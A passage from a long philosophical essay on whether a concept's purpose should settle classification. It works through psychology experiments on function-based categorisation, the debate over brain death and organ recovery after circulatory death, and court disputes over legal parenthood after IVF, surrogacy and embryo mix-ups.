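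### Glued mice and spider-like bees

Some psychologists and philosophers believe that function guides classification well beyond artifacts. Rose and Nichols (2019) call their version teleological essentialism, the view that people treat a thing's purpose, or telos, as at least part of what makes it the kind of thing it is. Their participants read about a bee that comes to look like a spider. They tend to say that it is a bee if it still makes honey and pollinates flowers, but not if it now spins webs to catch insects.

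In *Teleological Essentialism: Generalized* (2020), Rose and Nichols tested whether purpose also affects how people classify artifacts and nonliving natural things. They changed the things' outsides in one study, changed their insides in another, and asked about offspring in a third. Researchers use all three methods to detect belief in essences, and purpose influenced people's judgments in each. In *Teleological essentialism across development*, Rose, Jaramillo and colleagues found a similar effect in children aged 4 to 12, who were more likely to call a bee a spider if it had started to spin webs. The study included only 40 children, and changing the animal's purpose had about as much effect as changing its surface, so it isn't evidence that purpose matters more than looks.

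Purpose also affects whether people think several things make up a single object. In an experiment by Rose and Schaffer, someone superglues several mice together. Participants were more inclined to say that the mice made up a single thing if the result could detect bombs. Purpose also affects whether people think an object has survived a change. *Persistence Through Function Preservation* (Rose, 2015) used a version of the puzzle in which someone gradually replaces all the parts of an object and then reassembles the discarded ones. Asked which was the original, people tended to choose whichever object still performed the function.

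In *Folk Teleology Drives Persistence Judgments*, Rose, Schaffer and Tobia ran four studies to test whether people's judgments about whether something survives a change depend on its purpose or on whether they think the change was for the better. Using statistical models of cause and effect, they found that judgments about purpose directly influenced judgments about survival, and that value judgments did not.

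The claim that purpose is an *essence* is more doubtful. Eleonore Neufeld objects that a bee that suddenly spins webs has presumably changed inside, and that people may be responding to that hidden change, with the web as a symptom of it. Joo and Yousif (2022), in *Are we Teleologically Essentialist?*, replicated the main findings of Rose and Nichols but also found that internal changes to living things mattered at least as much as changes of purpose. This gives Neufeld some support, though the same result would be expected if people used both purpose and internal makeup.

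Neufeld's objection is weaker for teapots. People don't think a teapot changes inside when its owner starts watering plants with it. If purpose affects how people classify a teapot, it must do so without their believing that the teapot has changed internally.

### From a habit to a rule

Together, the experiments support only a weak form of the psychological claim. People use function to classify artifacts, and often prefer it to appearance, but they combine it with other information. "Function" also covers at least three facts, which can support different classifications. Malt and Johnson's participants were quite often unsure, which would be odd if they had a functional rule to apply.

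A stronger result wouldn't show that people *ought* to classify by function. Rose's own experiments helped to show how people think objects persist, but he thinks this popular view should be dismissed because it comes from a habit of finding purposes everywhere. People say that clouds are for raining, and even professional physicists tend to accept some explanations of this kind that they should reject. He concludes that metaphysicians needn't make their theories fit popular intuitions about whether an object survives.

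His argument is strong for clouds and bees, which no one designed, and weaker for artifacts. A teapot did have a maker with a purpose, so people who take that purpose into account aren't making a factual mistake. But they still need a reason to let it decide how they classify the object. A museum cataloguing kitchenware has good reason to sort by original design, whereas someone who wants to water the plants needs to know which object can pour water. A rule that tied every mark to its designer's purpose would exclude even handwritten names, since nobody designed the alphabet for signing contracts, as the majority in the emoji case pointed out.

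These experiments also don't directly test the functional criterion, which concerns what the *concept* of a teapot is for. The experimenters varied what teapots themselves are for, and a participant can always classify by the potter's intention without thinking about why people need a word for teapots.

Barbara Malt and Steven Sloman came closer to testing the criterion in 2007. They described an object made as a tea kettle that its owner later used as a watering can, and added a character who needed to talk about it to someone else. Participants accepted both names, and their preference depended on the conversation. Asking what the object "really" is may not avoid this effect of context, because people may also take that as a question about which word to use. If names vary with what a speaker is trying to communicate, people do adjust their classifications to a purpose, but that purpose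 is the speaker's and can change between conversations.

A similar experiment with signatures would describe the same thumbs-up emoji to two groups. One group would decide whether to start loading the flax, and the other whether to make a farmer pay damages for not delivering it. If the first group called the emoji a signature more often, that would be good evidence that people classify by what the classification is for. A judge would still have to decide which group's purpose the statute was meant to serve.

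## Death after the mechanical ventilator

Psychologists had to invent objects whose looks, origin and use supported different names. Doctors unintentionally produced real cases with similar conflicts in the mid-twentieth century, when they began keeping patients breathing by machine. Some of these patients had several of the usual signs of death and several of life, and someone had to decide whether they were dead.

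The signs of death had always come together because each failure brings on the others. The brain stem, the lower part of the brain, makes the chest muscles draw in air. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* explains, enough damage to the brain stopped a person's breathing, and that in turn stopped the heart. When the heart stopped first, the brain lost its blood supply and died within minutes. The body then cooled and began to decay. These events were never far apart, so nobody had to say which one was death.

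A mechanical ventilator breaks this chain by pushing air into the lungs. The heart generates its own beat, so it can keep beating without signals from the brain if it gets oxygen. Meanwhile, an injured brain may swell until the pressure in the skull keeps blood out, killing more of the brain. A patient in this state will never wake up or breathe unaided, but has a heartbeat and warm skin, and doesn't decay.

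### What the Harvard committee wanted

In *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), a Harvard Medical School committee chaired by Henry Beecher proposed a new criterion for declaring such patients dead. It gave two practical reasons. Keeping the patients on ventilators greatly burdened them, their families, hospitals, and other people who needed the beds. The old criteria could also cause controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplantation.

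The committee told doctors to check that the patient didn't respond even to intense pain, had no reflexes, and made no effort to breathe during three minutes off the ventilator. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would help confirm the result. Doctors also had to rule out a very low body temperature and sedative drugs, which can produce the same signs, and repeat the tests at least 24 hours later.

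Doctors were then to declare the patient dead before turning off the ventilator. Otherwise, they would be turning it off on someone who was still legally alive. *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) points out that in the late 1960s there was no consistent, accepted way to take a living patient in a coma off life support. A court established only in 1976, in the case of Karen Quinlan, that a patient's representative could decide to stop treatment. So in 1968 the word "dead" was used to permit withdrawing life support, a purpose it no longer needs to serve.

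The committee knew that the courts used an older criterion. In April 1957 Hugh and Lucy Smith had a car accident that killed him at the scene and left her unconscious in hospital for 17 days. In a later dispute over who had died first, one side argued that both had died in the accident, since neither ever regained consciousness. The Supreme Court of Arkansas refused to hear evidence for this, reasoning that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead."

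The committee observed that a missing heartbeat had been an accurate enough criterion of death because the brain always died soon after the heart stopped. This suggests that the heartbeat was only ever a sign of something else, but the committee never said what. It did say that an organ which can never function again is "for all practical purposes dead", but that doesn't explain why a person with a dead brain is dead, since a person with a dead kidney can still be alive.

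In the same year, surgeons in Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man who had suffered a brain haemorrhage after a fall. They operated about twenty hours after he reached hospital, without his family's consent, and the family sued for wrongful death. The surgeons won in 1972 because the court accepted that the state of Tucker's brain meant he was already dead. No American court had accepted this argument before.

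The philosopher Richard Roelofs later separated two questions that are easy to confuse. The semantic question is whether people with dead brains really are dead, in the way that squares are rectangles. The practical question is whether people should treat brain death as equivalent to death. Roelofs thought doctors could settle the practical question without settling the semantic one.

### One event behind two tests

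The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model for state laws that its drafters published in 1980, counts a person as dead if either of two conditions holds:

- "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions"
- "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem"

A Kansas statute of 1970 had also given two definitions, and critics complained that it seemed to create two kinds of death, one of them for organ donors. The presidential commission that backed the new act in 1981 therefore wanted to show that both conditions are signs of the same event. It argued that an organism dies when its body stops working as an integrated whole. A stopped heart shows that this has happened, and so does a dead brain, because the brain coordinates everything else. *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions* (Joffe, Khaira and de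 Caen, 2021) quotes the commission's view that "Only the brain can direct the entire organism." The commission thought that machines could typically keep the other organs going for several days at most without a working brain.

This rationale turned a practical proposal into a claim about what "death" means. If death had always been the loss of integrated functioning, then patients with dead brains were already dead, and the ventilator had only hidden their deaths.

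The commission otherwise avoided philosophy, because it wanted every state to pass the same law. By Clinton's count, thirty-seven have passed it. The neurologist James Bernat and two colleagues thought the act left too much unsaid. They proposed a statute that defined all death as the loss of brain function and treated a stopped heart as evidence of that loss when no machine is supporting the patient. The commission rejected such a statute as an unnecessary break with tradition.

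### Bodies that did not fall apart

The commission's rationale has a consequence that doctors can check, which is that a body without a working brain should soon break down. In 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon collected cases in which it hadn't. Joffe and colleagues give the numbers:

| Time the body lasted after brain death | Patients |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 161 |
| 2 weeks | 67 |
| 4 weeks | 32 |
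| 2 months | 15 |
| More than 6 months | 7 |

In the longest case, a boy's brain died from meningitis when he was four, and his body lived for another twenty years, mostly at home with a ventilator and a feeding tube. After his heart stopped, an autopsy found no identifiable brain tissue in his skull. Other bodies in this condition have healed wounds, fought infections, gone through puberty and carried pregnancies until the baby could survive outside the womb.

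These patients are not a representative sample. Most people whom doctors declare brain dead soon become organ donors or come off the ventilator, so nobody knows how many could have lasted for months. *Taking the pulse of brain death* (Gambardella, Nappi and colleagues, 2024) mentions the complaint that this makes brain death a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the commission held that *only* the brain can integrate the body, so Shewmon can refute that claim with one body that stays integrated for twenty years without a brain, even if the case is atypical.

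The best-known case, Jahi McMath's, is less clear evidence. Doctors in Oakland, California, declared her brain dead in December 2013, when she was 13, after complications from throat surgery. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law exempts people with religious objections from the brain criterion. She reportedly showed changes consistent with puberty there, according to HCPLive's *How Jahi McMath's Case Exposed the Limits of Brain Death* (2026). Her heart stopped in June 2018.

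*Lessons from the Case of Jahi McMath* reports that Shewmon examined McMath and studied videos and records. He concluded that she no longer met the criteria for brain death and had become minimally conscious. If he was right, part of her brain was working, so her survival doesn't show that a body can stay whole without a brain. It would show that a patient can pass the tests for irreversible loss of brain function and then recover some of it, which is more alarming for hospitals.

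### Are these patients dead?

One reply to Shewmon is that the ventilator integrates the body's functions, but a ventilator only moves air. It would not start a corpse's heart, because the heart also needs fluid with the right balance of salts and nutrients, which the kidneys, liver, glands and other organs maintain together. Joffe and colleagues conclude that patients who meet the tests for brain death are severely disabled living organisms.

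Shewmon supported this argument by comparing brain death with a high spinal cord injury, which can cut the brain off from most of the body. If the vagus nerve is cut too, the brain controls the body below the neck no more than a dead brain would. Yet nobody thinks that such a patient, awake and on a ventilator, is a living head attached to a collection of separate organs. *The Demise of Brain Death* (2022) argues more generally that if an organism stays whole in other illnesses when it loses a function or a machine replaces that function, the same should hold in brain death.

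The natural answer is that the patient with the spinal injury is conscious. That is a good reason to treat the two patients differently, but it abandons the commission's rationale because it relies on consciousness instead of integration. The philosopher Robert Veatch accepted this and argued that people die when they permanently lose consciousness, even if they can still breathe. On his view, permanently vegetative patients are also dead. Roelofs objected that a frog clearly survives the loss of much of its brain, and that it is hard to see why humans should be different.

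The President's Council on Bioethics (2008) conceded that brain-dead bodies can remain integrated, but still defended the brain criterion. It proposed that a living organism must do the "vital work" of dealing with its surroundings, which requires openness to the world, the ability to act on it and a felt need to do so. Joffe and colleagues object that this standard ignores the body's work on itself, so a fetus might count as dead. They add that a brain-dead body does take in nutrients, exchange gases and react to a surgeon's knife.

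McGee, Gardiner and Jansen (2023), in *A New Defense of Brain Death*, think the critics can be answered, but only if defenders admit that they have "slightly redefined" death. This seems the most candid defence. *Complexity of defining death* defends the criterion by arguing that an organism can be dead while some biological life continues in its remains. That is certainly true of ordinary corpses, in which some cells survive after the heart stops, but it doesn't settle how much life can continue before the organism counts as alive. According to *How many ways can you die?*, biologists have several concepts of an organism, which would mean there are several kinds of biological death.

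The classification has therefore stayed the same since 1968 while its defenders have changed their reasons for it. Such a change isn't always suspicious, because people could recognise water long before they knew it was H2O. But doctors had a strong practical need for this classification from the start, and that need explains its survival better than any of the biological theories do.

### What people use "dead" for

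Clinton describes death as a long biological process that people reduce to a single moment for social purposes. At that moment a patient turns into a corpse, and what others may do and must do changes all at once. These changes depend on different things, so a patient with a dead brain and a beating heart would reach them at different times:

| What death allows or begins | What this seems to depend on | When a ventilated patient gets there |
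|---|---|---|
| Ending treatment | The patient can't benefit any more | When the brain fails, or earlier |
| Organ donation | Surgeons won't harm or kill the donor | When the brain fails, if the harm depends on consciousness |
| Inheritance | A date that everyone can check | On whichever date the law picks |
| Burial | The body is no longer warm and breathing | After the heart stops |
| Mourning | The family believes that the person has gone | At different times for different families |

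By the earlier test for settled cases, this case is open, because counting the patient as dead serves some of these purposes and not others. Bioethics Today's *'Death' is Like 'Health'* similarly compares death to health, arguing that people want a theory of health to explain its biological, moral and political importance, but no single theory can.

One response is to base each rule on what matters for its purpose. *When are you dead enough to be a donor?* examines what people want the dead donor rule to protect. This rule forbids surgeons to take vital organs from a living person. Many people don't want to lose their organs while they are conscious or could become conscious again, and some also care about being able to breathe on their own. The paper therefore proposes declaring people dead when they have irreversibly lost both the capacity for consciousness and the capacity to breathe unaided.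 It adds that if people cared only about consciousness, the rule should refer to consciousness directly, preferably without calling its loss "death".

Joffe and colleagues would drop the dead donor rule and allow donation by patients now diagnosed as brain dead, with changes to consent and to the law on killing. Shewmon has proposed separate words for a person's passing away, which ends their relations with others, and for the later end of the organism. *Death pluralism* would permit more than one standard for death.

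Separating the jobs would make each rule easier to justify, but a single shared moment of death is also useful. A woman, a hospital and a bank need to agree on whether her husband has died, and she shouldn't have to ask the others which sense of the word they are using. Surgeons have another reason for caution, because telling people that surgeons may remove their organs while they are alive could make many refuse to donate, even if the surgery were harmless.

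### Restarting the blood after death

Doctors still declare most people dead under the first of the act's two conditions, when the heart stops. A newer technique for recovering organs, called normothermic regional perfusion, has made this condition controversial too. Doctors withdraw life support, wait some minutes after the heart stops, and declare death. The transplant team then pumps blood through part of the body to keep the organs healthy until surgeons remove them.

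If death is the irreversible loss of circulation, the donor seems not to have been dead, since the pump has just restored circulation. To avoid this conclusion, the team blocks blood flow to the brain, and supporters of the technique define death by the brain alone.

Canada adopted a brain-based definition of death in a 2023 clinical guideline. A European transplant society's panel of 42 experts from 18 countries also took this approach in *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death* (Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues, 2026). The panel voted in two rounds, counting 75 per cent agreement as consensus, and agreed that death should mean the permanent absence of brain function, whether the cause is a brain injury or a lack of blood. "Permanent" means that the function won't come back on its own and that nobody will restore it. Bernat, whose statute the commission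 had rejected four decades earlier, co-wrote the statement.

The panel also agreed that five minutes without circulation is long enough to wait before declaring death in adults. In a large study of patients who died after doctors withdrew life support, the longest delay before a heart restarted by itself was 4 minutes and 20 seconds. European countries currently require waits of 5 to 30 minutes, so whether a donor counts as dead at a given moment may depend on the country.

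The word "permanent" makes death depend partly on what other people are going to do. If two patients' hearts stopped five minutes ago and their bodies are in the same state, but a team is about to resuscitate only the first, then only the second is dead on this definition. Doctors already reason this way when a patient has refused resuscitation, and it rarely troubles anyone. Perfusion is harder to accept because the same team restarts circulation and acts to block blood flow to the brain. If the block failed and the brain recovered some function, the declaration of death would have been wrong.

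Procaccio and colleagues say that death should be defined without regard to donation, yet they claim that one advantage of their definition is that it fits current methods of recovering organs. About three quarters of the panel had also worked with donation or transplantation for at least ten years. These facts suggest that donation influenced which functions seemed important, though they don't make the definition wrong. The panel didn't agree on what examination doctors should carry out after the five minutes, or on a definition to recommend for adoption worldwide.

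### Whether the new concept told people what to do

Philosophers of technology say the ventilator caused a "conceptual disruption" of death, which Marchiori and Sta. Maria describe as an interruption in a concept's ability to perform its functions. A technology can cause such a disruption by creating something that no existing concept fits, or by bringing concepts that used to agree into conflict. The ventilator did both. Its patients were dead by one sign and alive by another, and at first there was no name for their condition. According to *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, "brain death" filled this gap and became indispensable for justifying new practices, such as disconnecting patients and taking their organs.

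In *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance*, Halsband (2025) argues that philosophers often overstate what a new concept can achieve in this way. The old concept of death guided people because it rested on moral considerations, and a new one can't restore that guidance unless its designers engage with those considerations. Halsband recommends reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together.

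The history supports Halsband only in part. Brain death gave doctors and courts a rule they have used for decades, and most families accept it. But the concept has resolved much less where people disagreed about the underlying moral questions.

Ludka, Hurse and Brummett (2025) surveyed 1,386 Americans for *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death*. They showed participants a short film about the basic facts, then described a brain-dead patient whose family insisted that death comes when the heart stops. Although 81.1 per cent correctly said that the patient was dead under US law, 41.9 per cent thought the hospital should have to continue treatment. So at least 23 per cent thought the hospital should have to keep treating a patient they knew was legally dead.

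The Uniform Law Commission began revising the American act in 2020 but paused the work indefinitely in 2023 over similar disagreements. One dispute was about the phrase "all functions of the entire brain". Under a literal reading, some patients who meet the bedside criteria for brain death are alive, because their hypothalamus still regulates the salt and water in their blood. This small region can keep some of its blood supply when the rest of the brain loses it.

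The 2023 American medical guideline allows doctors to declare patients dead even if their brains still regulate salt. Bioethics Today's *The Grey Matters* criticises this "quick dismissal" in a guideline that otherwise takes great care to avoid mistakes, and asks why it doesn't require a scan of blood flow in such patients. Judged by function, the doctors have a good case, because nobody's reasons for wanting to keep their organs depend on salt regulation. But that is a reason to change the act, and it doesn't show that these patients already meet the condition as written.

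Another proposal was to let families throughout the country refuse the brain criterion, as New Jersey does. Choi (2024) defends such a choice in *The conceptual injustice of the brain death standard*. Choi follows Thomasson in asking what the concept does for its users, and answers that brain death mainly serves hospitals, by freeing beds and protecting surgeons. For some families, registering a relative as dead means giving up on them. A choice would respect those families, but it wouldn't settle what happens when two parents disagree about their child, or who should pay for years of care.

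California and New York have more modest laws, which leave the definition of death unchanged but require hospitals to reasonably accommodate families who object. This can mean keeping the ventilator on for a limited time after death is declared. The patient is legally dead while treatment continues, and the family has some time to accept the death before the heart stops.

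## Parenthood after assisted reproduction

For most of history, the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic mother. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) separated these roles, roughly as ventilators separated signs of death that used to occur together. Embryologists fertilise eggs in a dish and doctors place an embryo in a womb, so one woman can supply the egg, a second can carry the pregnancy and a third can intend to raise the child. By the time a court hears a dispute over parenthood, someone has often been caring for the child for years.

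If one woman provides the egg, another gives birth, and the law allows only one mother, the functional criterion is not enough to settle which woman that is. Counting either as the mother might serve the concept's purpose. Judges then have to say why one choice serves it better, and they may settle on whichever purpose favours the woman they already prefer. One check is to ask whether the same purpose would have supported choosing the other woman if the facts had been different.

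### Intention in California

Crispina Calvert had had a hysterectomy but could still produce eggs. In January 1990 she and her husband Mark agreed to pay Anna Johnson $10,000 to carry an embryo made from their egg and sperm. Relations between the Calverts and Johnson broke down during the pregnancy, and both women claimed to be the mother of the boy born that September.

In *Johnson v. Calvert* (1993), the California Supreme Court had to apply a 1975 statute to a surrogacy case. The statute was meant to end the legal distinction between legitimate and illegitimate children, and its drafters weren't thinking of surrogacy. The majority said that courts often apply statutes to facts nobody foresaw, and gave the example of a burglary conviction for entering a home to sell fraudulent securities.

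Under the statute, a woman could prove she was a child's mother by showing that she had given birth or by a blood test. Each woman had one kind of proof, but the majority held that a child could have only one natural mother. It chose Calvert because she had intended to bring about the birth and raise the child as her own. The majority reasoned that the boy would not have existed without the Calverts' plan, and that children's interests are unlikely to conflict with those of the adults who chose to have them.

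Justice Kennard, dissenting, pointed out that the boy wouldn't have existed without Johnson either. She thought giving parenthood to whoever had the idea for a child treated the child like an invention. Under the majority's rule, a genetic mother who had planned to raise the child would always win against a surrogate, even if the genetic mother was a drug addict and the surrogate would be a good parent. Kennard would have decided the case by the child's best interests. The majority answered that courts should settle who the parents are before they consider custody, and that other laws protect children from unfit parents.

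Kennard was right that the rule determines the result in surrogacy cases, but it doesn't always favour the genetic parent. The majority noted that a woman who gives birth from a donated egg, intending to raise the child, is its natural mother. LexPlug's *John A. v. Buzzanca* summarises a 1998 case in which a married couple had a surrogate carry an embryo from anonymous donors. An appeal court held that the couple were the parents, although neither had any biological link to the child. The rule made the husband a parent even though he had left the marriage and no longer wanted responsibility for the child. The purpose of honouring intentions therefore decided cases once the judges had adopted it, but they took it from the writings of legal scholars, not from the statute.

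### Birth in Britain

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 says that the woman who carries a child, "and no other woman", is its mother. The rule goes back to 1984, when the Warnock committee, which advised the government on fertility treatment, proposed that a woman who gave birth from a donated egg should be the mother for all purposes. The rule gives every child a mother at birth and identifies her without a genetic test.

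In surrogacy, the British rule leads to the opposite result from *Johnson*. Anna Johnson would have been the mother, and the Calverts would have had to apply for a parental order, a court order that transfers parenthood. The surrogate normally has to agree, and her agreement doesn't count until six weeks after the birth. The rule's original purpose can't explain this use of it, because the woman who gives birth doesn't plan to raise the child. Defenders can say the rule now protects her freedom to change her mind. In 2023 the law commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland proposed that, in approved arrangements, the intended parents should be the legal parents from birth, with a period in which the surrogate could withdraw her consent. If that period would protect her well enough, the case for applying the rule to surrogacy is weaker.

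The rule does not cover fathers. After a clinic in Leeds fertilised a woman's eggs with the wrong man's sperm, the High Court held in 2003 that this man was the legal father of her twins. Her husband was not their legal father because he had not agreed to treatment with another man's sperm, but he and the woman continued to raise them.

### One girl and two couples

In February 2022 staff at the Assuta hospital in Rishon LeZion, Israel, placed one couple's embryo in another woman's womb. Neither couple knew. Doctors found a heart defect late in the pregnancy, and a genetic test then revealed the mistake. The woman and her partner refused advice to end the pregnancy, and she had a procedure on the fetus that put her life at risk. Their daughter was born in October 2022, but the genetic parents weren't identified until September 2023.

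A Family Court judge awarded the girl to her genetic parents in November 2024 because he considered this to be in her best interests. According to BioNews, he thought living with them would benefit her "future identity" and connect her to the family's genealogy. The District Court reversed the decision in March 2025. It preferred the birth mother partly because birth is easier to establish than a genetic link, but also because of the girl's poor health and her attachment to the couple who had raised her. Both courts considered the girl's interests, but they disagreed about whether it would be worse for her to grow up outside her genetic family or to lose the only parents she knew.

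The child's interests had also changed with time. The social workers who wanted her to stay where she was said they would have recommended placing her with the genetic parents if the hearing had taken place soon after her birth. The genetic parents objected that this reasoning rewards whoever can prolong a case.

Israel's Supreme Court ruled for the birth parents by four to one in May 2025, according to Israel National News. Justice Yael Wilner wrote the main opinion (case 69395-03-25). No Israeli statute covered embryo mix-ups, and judges must first try to fill such a gap by analogy. Wilner adopted the view of Aharon Barak, a former president of the court, that an analogy depends on whether the purpose of the existing rule extends to the new facts. This test is close to the functional criterion.

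Wilner found her rule in Israel's surrogacy law. The intended parents normally become the legal parents by court order, but if a court allows the surrogate to withdraw from the agreement, it must declare her the mother. Wilner read this clause as meant to settle competing claims based on birth and genetics when no agreement is in force. That purpose also covered the mix-up, and the birth mother's case was stronger than a surrogate's because she had never agreed to give up the child.

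BC Law Magazine's *Legal Parenthood in the Age of Reproductive Errors* (2025) reports that Justice Daphne Barak-Erez objected in her dissent that surrogacy and egg donation depend on consent, and nobody had consented to the mix-up. Her objection is strong because one could also describe the surrogacy law as carrying out the adults' original plan, since a surrogate may withdraw only if circumstances have changed and the child won't suffer. Described this way, it is much less clear that the law favours the birth mother.

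Wilner's conclusion therefore depended largely on her choice of description. The official notes to a bill on egg donation gave her some independent support, since they said that the woman who gives birth is in any case regarded as the mother, but if that was already the rule, she didn't need the analogy.

The genetic parents had asked the court to apply the American test of intention. Wilner refused because he thought an Israeli court should fill gaps in the law from Israeli law. The test might not have helped, because both couples had gone to the hospital intending to have a child and raise it.

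They also argued that people would avoid IVF if a clinic's mistake could mean losing their genetic child. Justice Yechiel Kasher, who agreed with Wilner, replied that women would also avoid it if they might have to hand over a baby they had carried. Ruling for the birth mother made the genetic parents egg and sperm donors against their will, but he thought it would be clearly worse to make her a surrogate against hers by ruling for them. He would have decided the same way just after the birth. His argument is more candid than the analogy because he states which loss he thinks matters more.

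The table sets out what would have reversed four of these decisions.

| Decision | Purpose | What would have reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| California majority, 1993 | Carrying out the plan that led to the child | The birth mother had planned to raise the child herself |
| British statute | Making it certain who the mother is | Nothing, at the time of birth |
| Israeli Family Court, 2024 | The child's best interests | Stronger evidence that moving would harm her |
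| Wilner's opinion, 2025 | Settling a contest where there is no agreement | A surrogacy agreement still in force |

Purpose had a clearer effect on who became the girl's father. The birth mother's partner had no genetic link to the girl, but the Jerusalem Post reports that the District Court recognised him as her father so that she wouldn't have two sets of parents. Wilner agreed with the result. Israeli law already allowed a genetic parent's partner to become a parent, and she extended this to a birth mother's partner. Justice Alex Stein thought fatherhood was a biological fact that no court could change. He would have named the genetic father but still left the girl with the couple raising her.

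In June 2025 the court's president, Yitzhak Amit, refused a further hearing, as Israel National News reported. The judgment had left in place a plan for the girl to have a relationship with her genetic parents, but they said they still hadn't been allowed to meet her.

American courts have tended to favour genetic parents in the few reported mix-ups, according to BC Law Magazine. In Georgia, Krystena Murray gave up a five-month-old boy in 2024 after his genetic parents sued for custody. ynet's *The Embryo Mix-Up Affair* (2026) reports that in a Florida case, Tiffany Score and Steven Mills will keep the girl Score gave birth to, by agreement with the girl's genetic parents. The agreement settles who will raise her without a ruling on what makes someone a mother.

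### Whether there can be more than one

Judges had to choose between the women in these disputes because they assumed a limit on the number of parents. In *Johnson*, the American Civil Liberties Union suggested that the boy had two mothers. The majority rejected this, saying it would diminish Calvert's role. Wilner turned down a similar proposal for three parents, because Israeli law allows only two and the genetic parents hadn't properly raised the point. Walla reports that another Israeli court refused to let bereaved parents use their dead son's sperm under an arrangement that would have created "triple parenthood".

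Wilner also argued against dividing legal responsibility in the Assuta case because the girl often needed quick medical decisions and two households would probably quarrel over them. This is a good reason to limit who can authorise surgery, but it doesn't show that only one woman can be her mother.

California later relaxed its limit of one mother per child. In *K.M. v. E.G.* (2005), a woman had given her eggs to her partner, who gave birth to twins, and the state's Supreme Court held that both women were the twins' mothers. Justice Werdegar dissented from the result but agreed that a child can have two mothers. She thought the limit stated in *Johnson* applied to cases like *Johnson* itself, where the second mother would be unwanted. Since 2014, California courts have been able to recognise more than two parents if a limit of two would harm the child.

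Rabbis disagree about whether the genetic mother or the birth mother is the mother in Jewish law, which affects whether a child is Jewish. If only one of the women is Jewish, a rabbi may ask the child to convert as a precaution before marrying as a Jew, so that nobody has to decide which woman is the mother. But as the Israeli Supreme Court judgment points out, this approach doesn't help a court decide which of two rival parents should be the child's guardian.

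### The mitochondrial donor

Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause fatal disease. In the method used in Britain, embryologists fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg with the father's sperm. They then remove the chromosomes from both fertilised eggs and put the parents' chromosomes into the donor's, which still has its healthy mitochondria.

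In July 2025 a team in Newcastle announced the first eight British births from this method in papers in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The babies were four girls and four boys, including one pair of identical twins. The share of faulty mitochondrial DNA in their blood ranged from undetectable to 16 per cent.

Newspapers called children born through mitochondrial donation "three-parent babies". Before Parliament approved the method in 2015, the British government rejected this description, arguing that the genes behind personal characteristics are on the chromosomes. The donor supplies 37 genes, compared with about 20,000 from the parents. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, had also concluded in 2012 that the donor wasn't a second mother.

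The number of genes can't be the whole reason a mitochondrial donor isn't a legal parent. An ordinary egg donor contributes about half of a child's chromosomes and isn't a legal parent in Britain either, because she didn't carry the child. That rule already excluded mitochondrial donors, regardless of how many genes they contribute. The government's argument served mainly to reassure people that the method wouldn't disturb ordinary family relationships, though this doesn't make it wrong. A child's survival may also depend on those 37 genes, so "personal characteristics" leaves out something important that the donor provides.

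The size of a donor's genetic contribution seems to affect what a child may learn about the donor. People conceived from donated eggs under the current rules can find out the donor's identity at 18, whereas those born after mitochondrial donation can get only limited, non-identifying information, from the age of 16. Lawmakers could treat genetic origin as a matter of degree here because telling a child about a donor doesn't take parental authority away from anyone.

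### Embryos without fertilisation

Scientists can now make structures that resemble early embryos without using an egg or sperm. In 2023 Jacob Hanna's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel grew human stem cells into a model that looked much like an embryo 14 days after fertilisation. Only a few in every hundred attempts worked. Under a law that defines an embryo by fertilisation, even a perfect model would not be an embryo.

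Britain had faced a similar problem with cloning. Its 1990 law described an embryo as a live human embryo "where fertilisation is complete", but scientists clone an embryo without fertilisation, by putting the nucleus of a body cell into an egg. Bruno Quintavalle, a campaigner against cloning, argued that this left cloned embryos unregulated. The House of Lords disagreed in 2003. Lord Bingham reasoned that Parliament had wanted to control the use of live human embryos outside the body, and had mentioned fertilisation only because it knew of no other way to make one. He added that a law about dogs can't cover cats, but can cover animals that people later come to regard as dogs.

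The judges did decide that case by the statute's purpose, which they could identify from its other provisions, and the opposite reading would have left cloning outside the controls. Stem-cell models are harder to include because they don't start from an egg. Parliament changed the wording in 2008, but the law still defines "embryo" as a live human embryo, which doesn't help decide whether a model is one.

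*An ethical framework for human embryology with embryo models* (2023), by Nicolas Rivron and colleagues, proposes defining an embryo by its developmental potential, as a group of human cells that could form a fetus, together with supporting elements that perform the functions of the placenta and womb. Dutch law already defined an embryo by its capacity to grow into a human being. Many countries forbid researchers to grow embryos beyond 14 days. If the purpose of such limits is to protect something that could become a baby, it shouldn't matter how it began. A definition by potential would also stop researchers from avoiding the limits by using a new method, while leaving them free to study models that couldn't develop very far.

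Nobody can ethically test a human embryo model's potential by putting it in a womb. Rivron and colleagues suggested instead checking how reliably human models develop in the laboratory and whether similar animal models produce living, fertile animals. When researchers in China put monkey embryo models into eight monkeys, three showed early signs of pregnancy, but none of the pregnancies lasted.

The definition also excludes some things that existing laws protect. Some fertilised embryos have genetic faults that prevent them from ever forming a fetus. Researchers could also disable a gene in a model so that it never could, and then grow it for longer. This is acceptable if the purpose is to protect potential babies. If the purpose is to prevent suffering, a model that grew nerve tissue might need protection even though it could never be born. (Whether either gives it the moral status of a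 human being is a separate question.)

Regulators can set some limits without settling the definition. In 2025 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many scientists follow, said that nobody should put a human embryo model in a womb or grow one to the point where it could survive as a baby.

As a precaution, they can also extend embryo protections to doubtful models. This may delay research that would help patients, but it does not reduce the protection of other embryos. The Israeli judges could not take a similar precaution by giving both couples full parental authority, because either couple could then have blocked the other's decision about the girl's next heart operation.

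## Which successor keeps the role when a concept splits

Ventilators and IVF each separated roles that a single concept had always combined. Einstein's theory of relativity did the same to the concept of mass. The roles of mass are equations, so we can calculate how well each successor satisfies them.

### One kilogram at 0.6 of the speed of light

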